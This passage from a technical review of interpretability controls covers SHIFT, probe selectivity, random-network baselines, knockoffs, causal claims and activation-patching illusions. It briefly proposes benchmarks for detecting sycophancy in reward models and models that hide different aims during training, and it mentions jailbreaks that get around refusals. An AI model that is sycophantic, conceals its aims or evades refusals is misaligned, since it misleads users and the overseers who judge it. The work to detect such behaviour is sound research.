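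The researchers then found the 67 autoencoder features that most affected the classifier, examined them by hand and judged 55 irrelevant to occupation. Deleting those raised accuracy to 88.5%. Retraining the classifier on the same biased data, with the features still deleted, raised it to 93.1%, about the same as training on balanced data (93.0%). SHIFT used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, and the researchers did not need to know in advance that gender was the problem.

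Critics later divided the 55 features into 10 from the embedding layer, where each token has the same vector whatever its context, and 45 from later in the model. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Deleted features | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
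| Only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the 45 later features | 84% | 58.5% |

Deleting the ten embedding features worked better than deleting all 45 later ones, especially for the worst group. Deleting the later features as well added only about three points of accuracy.

The critics also tried deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, without using an autoencoder. A classifier trained on the first layer's activations for these texts was 93.7% accurate. One trained on the layer that Marks and colleagues had used was 86.5% accurate, slightly worse than SHIFT before retraining. With another model, the critics reached 92.7% using only the embeddings, averaged over each text, so this version of the task hardly requires a language model.

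SHIFT can reveal the cue, whereas deleting gendered words requires someone to know already that gender is the cue. So none of this shows that SHIFT is a bad method, and the critics don't claim that it is. But if the cue consists mainly of words like "she", an autoencoder that had learned only individual words could do well. Marks and colleagues found that deleting neurons was much less effective (75.5% accuracy) than deleting their features, but they didn't compare their features with individual words.

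The task has since become a standard way to compare autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated it and introduced a score:

score = (accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training data − original accuracy).

By this formula, all 55 features would score 0.86 and the ten embedding features 0.76, so most of a high score could come from recognising words. *SAEBench* (2025) extended the test to Amazon reviews, where word counts would probably also be a strong baseline. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still compares its method with SHIFT on the biographies.

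### A task that needs more than words

A harder benchmark would need a cue and a concept that individual words can't separate. For example, "Yes, you're right" is correct if the user is right but sycophantic if the user is wrong, so deleting words from the answer can't remove sycophancy and leave correctness. The critics suggest testing SHIFT on this distinction in *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They also suggest using it to tell apart models that behave identically in training but have different aims.

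Such a benchmark would still need a test set in which the cue and the concept vary separately, though the method being tested must not use that set. For sycophancy, researchers could take questions with known answers and randomly vary whether the user states the right answer. Hidden aims are harder, because researchers would probably have to train them into the models, and that training could introduce new cues.

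Before crediting an autoencoder for a high score, researchers should also try three simpler methods: deleting words, training a classifier on the embeddings, and deleting only the embedding features. If any of these does nearly as well as the full method, the task is too easy to show whether the deeper features help.

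## Controls for chance, probe capacity and causal role

Most of the tests so far start from a suspected cue, such as the format of a prompt. Researchers also use controls that work for almost any finding and don't require guessing a cue. These controls can show that a result comes from chance, from the probe's own ability to learn, or from something the model never uses, but most of them can't detect a cue.

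### Random labels for every word

A probe with enough adjustable weights might learn a task from its labels, whatever the model's activations represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. Their main example was a probe that reads the activations for one word and chooses that word's part of speech from 45 tags, such as "singular noun".

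For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammar can't predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

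| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it could memorise most of the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the network to 10 hidden units made it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

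### Whether memorising is a fault

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, think researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, even if it memorises. They treat probing as a way to estimate *mutual information*, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the tag. Any probe gives a lower limit:

mutual information ≥ uncertainty without the activations − the probe's average loss.

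A better probe has a lower loss and so gives a tighter limit. Pimentel and colleagues add that memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also say that the control task doesn't resemble language, because it gives each word one fixed random tag, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

One suggested control is to compare a probe on the activations with a probe on a fixed vector for each word. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part-of-speech tag is 3.61 bits. A probe on a multilingual version of BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fixed vectors reduced it to 0.39. BERT's use of context therefore removed a further 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT beat the fixed vectors in only five of the eleven languages tested. Predicting the grammatical relation between two words depends more on context, but BERT's advantage on that task was still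 at most about 12%.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under their approach, a perfect probe would measure a property of English and reveal nothing about BERT. BERT almost certainly never produces the same activations for two different sentences, so its activations contain exactly as much information as the text. Researchers usually probe a model to learn how easily information can be extracted from it, and Pimentel and colleagues leave others to define "easily". Selectivity is a rough attempt to measure that ease, so their objection doesn't make it useless.

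Selectivity also depends on the model being probed. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Accuracy on the random tags fell from 48.8% with GPT-2 to 35.8% with the copy for a linear probe, from 69.6% to 45.7% for a small neural network, and from 74.5% to 7.7% for a third method, which trains a prefix that makes the model itself output the tag. If this accuracy reflected only the probe's capacity, it should have been the same for both models.

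The prefix method was the least selective of the three on normal GPT-2. But on the random copy it scored lowest on the real tags, at 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag. By that measure it learned the least on its own, so the two controls lead to different conclusions about which method is best.

### A selective probe that reads a cue

Suppose a researcher used a control task to check the probe trained on Spanish code and English prose. On held-out passages of the same kind, the probe would be 100% accurate whether it detects language or code. For the control, the researcher labels each passage according to its first word, with a label chosen at random for each word. Neither language nor code predicts these labels, so a probe that can't memorise them scores about 50%. Selectivity is then about 50 points, the maximum for two equally common labels, whichever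 property the original probe detects.

A control task can therefore detect memorisation but not a cue that really predicts the labels. In a mild example, Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's fixed word vectors through an untrained network, which had learned no grammar from context. A linear probe on this network was 96.3% accurate and still had a selectivity of 20.6, presumably because a word's identity and spelling reveal most of its likely tag.

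### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also bases its main argument on random networks. If a method finds an explanation in a network that has learned nothing, the same kind of explanation is weak evidence about a trained one. The paper's random-BERT demonstration also included a search that found activation patterns correlated with sentiment, but according to the paper, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove them. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with guessing but not compared with a random network.

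The paper therefore proposes running the whole analysis on *B* randomised copies of the model and calculating

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (*B* + 1).

With 100 copies, the lowest possible *p* is about 0.01. The paper applied this test to three probing tasks:

- *Sentiment.* Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but at no layer was the result statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies.
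- *Parts of speech.* Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the copies.
- *Coordinates of places.* Here the copies of Pythia-160M kept the trained word embeddings. These embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after passing through random layers. The trained model's final layers were clearly better than that.

According to the paper, the outer layers of BERT do contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is already in the word embeddings and persists through random layers. Similarly, a non-significant result for sentiment doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about it.

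A random network is a good control for information already in the input, because it still produces different activations for different words. A linear probe can use these differences much as a classifier would use word counts. For example, the words "choice" and "would" helped to distinguish test prompts from users' requests, and they would probably help in a random network too.

Comparing the trained model with randomly initialized copies is a poor control for a cue that the model has learned to compute. Suppose a lie detector actually tracks how likely a text is. A random network hasn't learned which texts are likely, so the probe on the trained model could easily beat those on all 100 copies and get a *p* of 0.01. The test would correctly show that the probe reads something the model learned in training, but not whether that is truth or likelihood.

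The choice of random network also matters, because randomising everything tests whether training contributed anything, while keeping the embeddings tests what the later layers contributed. The paper also suggests using partly trained versions of the model, and shuffling the labels to test whether a score could be luck.

### Fake copies of features

Luck is a bigger problem when researchers search through thousands of features. Among 512 features with no relation to a label, about 26 would pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this using *knockoffs*, a method from statistics that compares each feature with a fake copy. The experiment used 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, and a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M. It has five steps:

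1. Record the features' activity on every sentence and keep the 512 most active features out of 32,768.
2. Generate a fake copy of each feature. The copies should correlate with one another and with the other features just as the originals do, but the procedure that makes them never sees the sentiment labels.
3. Train a single classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 originals and copies, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
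4. Score each feature by the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight. Call this *W*.
5. Choose a threshold *t* and keep the features with a *W* of at least *t*.

The threshold relies on a symmetry. The classifier can't tell a useless feature from its copy, so a useless feature is as likely to have a *W* of −0.2 as 0.2. The number of features far below zero therefore gives an estimate of how many useless ones are equally far above it. The method takes the smallest *t* for which

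(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / number of features with *W* ≥ *t* ≤ 0.1.

Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a *W* of −0.158 or lower. If the method's assumptions hold, false discoveries should average no more than 10% of the selected features over repeated experiments, though the share in any one experiment could be higher.

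The copies have to follow the same joint distribution as the real features, but Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution. Autoencoder features are usually zero and never negative, and one of the ten top-ranked features was active on only 5% of sentences. Normally distributed copies look quite different, so the symmetry may not hold exactly.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal. That conclusion is too strong, because a feature can fail when its signal is weak or when a similar feature already supplies the same information. Enkhbayar describes the features with the most negative scores as misleading, but under this method useless features are expected to get such scores by chance.

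Even with perfect copies, knockoffs would not show whether a feature tracks a cue or the task. They limit false claims that a feature is associated with the labels, and in a confounded dataset the cue really is associated with them. If a researcher used knockoffs to find features that separate chains of thought from web pages, a feature for "wait" could easily pass and count as a true discovery, because the word is more common in the chains of thought.

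### Three kinds of causal claim

None of these controls shows whether the model uses what a researcher found. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims using the *causal ladder*, a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They illustrate its three levels with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- *Association.* A probe predicts from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal is readable there, but not that the layer computes it.
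- *Intervention.* Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows that the edit works on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the model's only mechanism for refusal, or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).
- *Counterfactual.* On one particular prompt the model complied, but a certain change to its activations would have made it refuse. This holds for that prompt, and applying it to others takes further assumptions about how the model works.

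In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They blame the field's loose vocabulary, in which "encodes" can describe either a correlation or a cause, and don't conclude that the findings are wrong.

Interventions can also give ambiguous results. *The Dead Salmons* describes a network that copies its input to two units, A and B, and switches its output on if either unit is on. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the other carries the same signal. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both reproduce the network perfectly, so we can't tell from their scores which is right. Switching on either unit while the input is off turns the output on, which shows that the output depends on both.

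### Averages over a set of prompts

An intervention also depends on the prompts used to test it. Researchers usually report its average effect, which is

average effect = sum over kinds of prompt of (share of prompts × effect on that kind).

Suppose an ablation lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 2 points on one template and has no effect on another. The average effect is 1 point if the test set uses both templates equally, 1.8 if 90% of the prompts use the first, and 0 if they all use the second. Each average measures a causal effect, but its size depends on the mix of templates in the test set.

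*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal online note, describes two cases from its author's own research. In one, ablations over the whole dataset suggested that an autoencoder feature mattered for choosing between two names. The feature's activations then showed that it was involved only when the giver's name came first. The same difference in name order later split the circuits for this task into two groups.

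The other case was a direction for steering a model's answers about gun rights. As the researchers increased the steering strength, the average answer shifted smoothly as intended, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved the opposite way.

The author recommends reporting the variation between examples as well as the average. This is only a partial solution, because high variance can have many causes, and testing enough possible splits will eventually turn up one that seems to explain it by chance. In a comment, the author guessed that spurious factors did not unduly influence the circuit containing the name feature, but had not tested this rigorously.

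Causal role is easier to check in a neural network than in most sciences. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without an edit and record the difference for each prompt, whereas a doctor can't give one patient both the drug and the placebo at the same time. Joshi and colleagues still consider counterfactual claims hard to verify, partly because someone has to decide which other parts of the computation stay fixed. Effects on individual prompts also don't show what would happen on kinds of prompts that the researcher didn't test.

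### Patching a single direction

Some interventions change the model's answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The main dispute about this concerns *patching*, which means replacing some activations with those from another prompt. Researchers who replace only the part along one direction may hope to show that this direction represents particular information.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

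0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = *x*.

The first unit is *disconnected*, because nothing uses its output. The second is *dormant*, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Another possible direction is made of equal parts of the first and second units. Patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for input 5, even though the patch doesn't change the unit that carries the signal. The disconnected first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers this difference to the dormant second unit.

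Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the name-choosing task. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, and searched for the direction that best made the model choose the wrong name. They searched in an MLP block that the original study had found unimportant, and in the *residual stream*, the running total to which all the heads and blocks add their outputs. They also removed from each direction the part that later components ignore, which for the residual stream was the part that the name mover heads ignore.

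| What the patch replaced | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |

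A drop of more than 100% means that the model gave the wrong name a higher score than the right one on average. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, but the direction in the MLP block fails both. Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on activity that does not influence the next layer, and replacing the whole block slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name.

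Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. Repeating the search with random weights can therefore reveal a problem that held-out data can't.

### Whether the dormant direction is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that inputs naturally cause variation in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a good direction will usually include some of this variation. They agree that such effects will be common in MLP blocks, but call them an ordinary feature of how networks spread information over many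 units.

The test can reject a good direction, such as the third unit of the small network, which carries the signal. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output and patching what was left raised the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect disappeared.

This calculation depends on the length of the remaining part, which is shorter than the original direction. Wu and colleagues left it that way, but Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching the whole line along which that part lies, which amounts to scaling it back to full length. The output is then 5, and the third unit passes. The misleading direction also passes, because this network has only one output and every remaining part lies along the same line. The small network illustrates the mechanism well, but it can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call its distinction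 between good and misleading directions artificial.

Wu and colleagues' other objections concern the experiments on real models. They interpret the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that a preference can fall by half without affecting any answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. But GPT-2's preference on this task is much stronger, with average odds of about 33 to 1. A 46.7% drop in that preference lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. As Makelov and colleagues argue, this is a substantial effect for one component, though it rarely changes the answer.

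Makelov and colleagues also found directions that made a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may only return the other fact's answer. This objection seriously weakens the experiment as evidence about how models store facts, but it doesn't affect the name-choosing result, which came from held-out sentences.

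The two groups agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found that the MLP blocks carry little or no information about the order of the names. Patching along the misleading direction does change the model's preference, but this is poor evidence that the model normally uses that direction, because replacing the whole block doesn't have the same effect.

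Replacing the whole block isn't a perfect check either, because it would also show no effect if the block contained the information twice, with effects that cancel out. Wu and colleagues note that the small network is such a case, since *x* − *x* + *x* is also *x*. Makelov and colleagues accept the possibility but find it implausible that so many MLP blocks would contain such a balanced pair.

Later studies address this concern. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also compares learned directions with patches of the whole state, and notes that a misleading patch can be no larger than the natural difference between two prompts. Checking that the edited activations are of a normal size would therefore miss it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) selects groups of directions that are nearly independent of one another, without regard to their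 effect on the output, and patches them in the residual stream. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tests detectors of misleading interventions on cases where the correct answer is known.

### Which control detects which failure

The table also includes the more specific tests from earlier sections, most of which require someone to name the cue first.

| Control | Failure it can detect | What it can miss |
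|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | The probe memorises the labels | Any cue that predicts the real labels |
| Same analysis on random networks | The information was already in the input, or the method finds something everywhere | A cue that the model learned to compute |
| Knockoffs | Features match the labels by luck | Features that match a cue in the dataset |
| Effect reported for each prompt | The average comes from some of the prompts, or hides opposite effects | Kinds of prompt missing from the set |
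| Patching the whole component | A direction works by a route the model doesn't normally use | Opposite effects that cancel out inside the component |
| Word counts or other text-only baselines | The words alone give the label away | Cues that depend on context, such as obedience |
| Inserting typical words into other text | A feature responds to those words | Longer patterns of wording |
| Crossing the concept with the cue | The finding follows the cue | Cues that nobody crossed, such as the source |
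| Regressing out the cue | Accuracy depends on the cue, if the concept also varies separately | Cues that nobody measured |
| Test set where concept and cue disagree | A detector follows the cue more strongly than the concept | Cues that the test set doesn't oppose |
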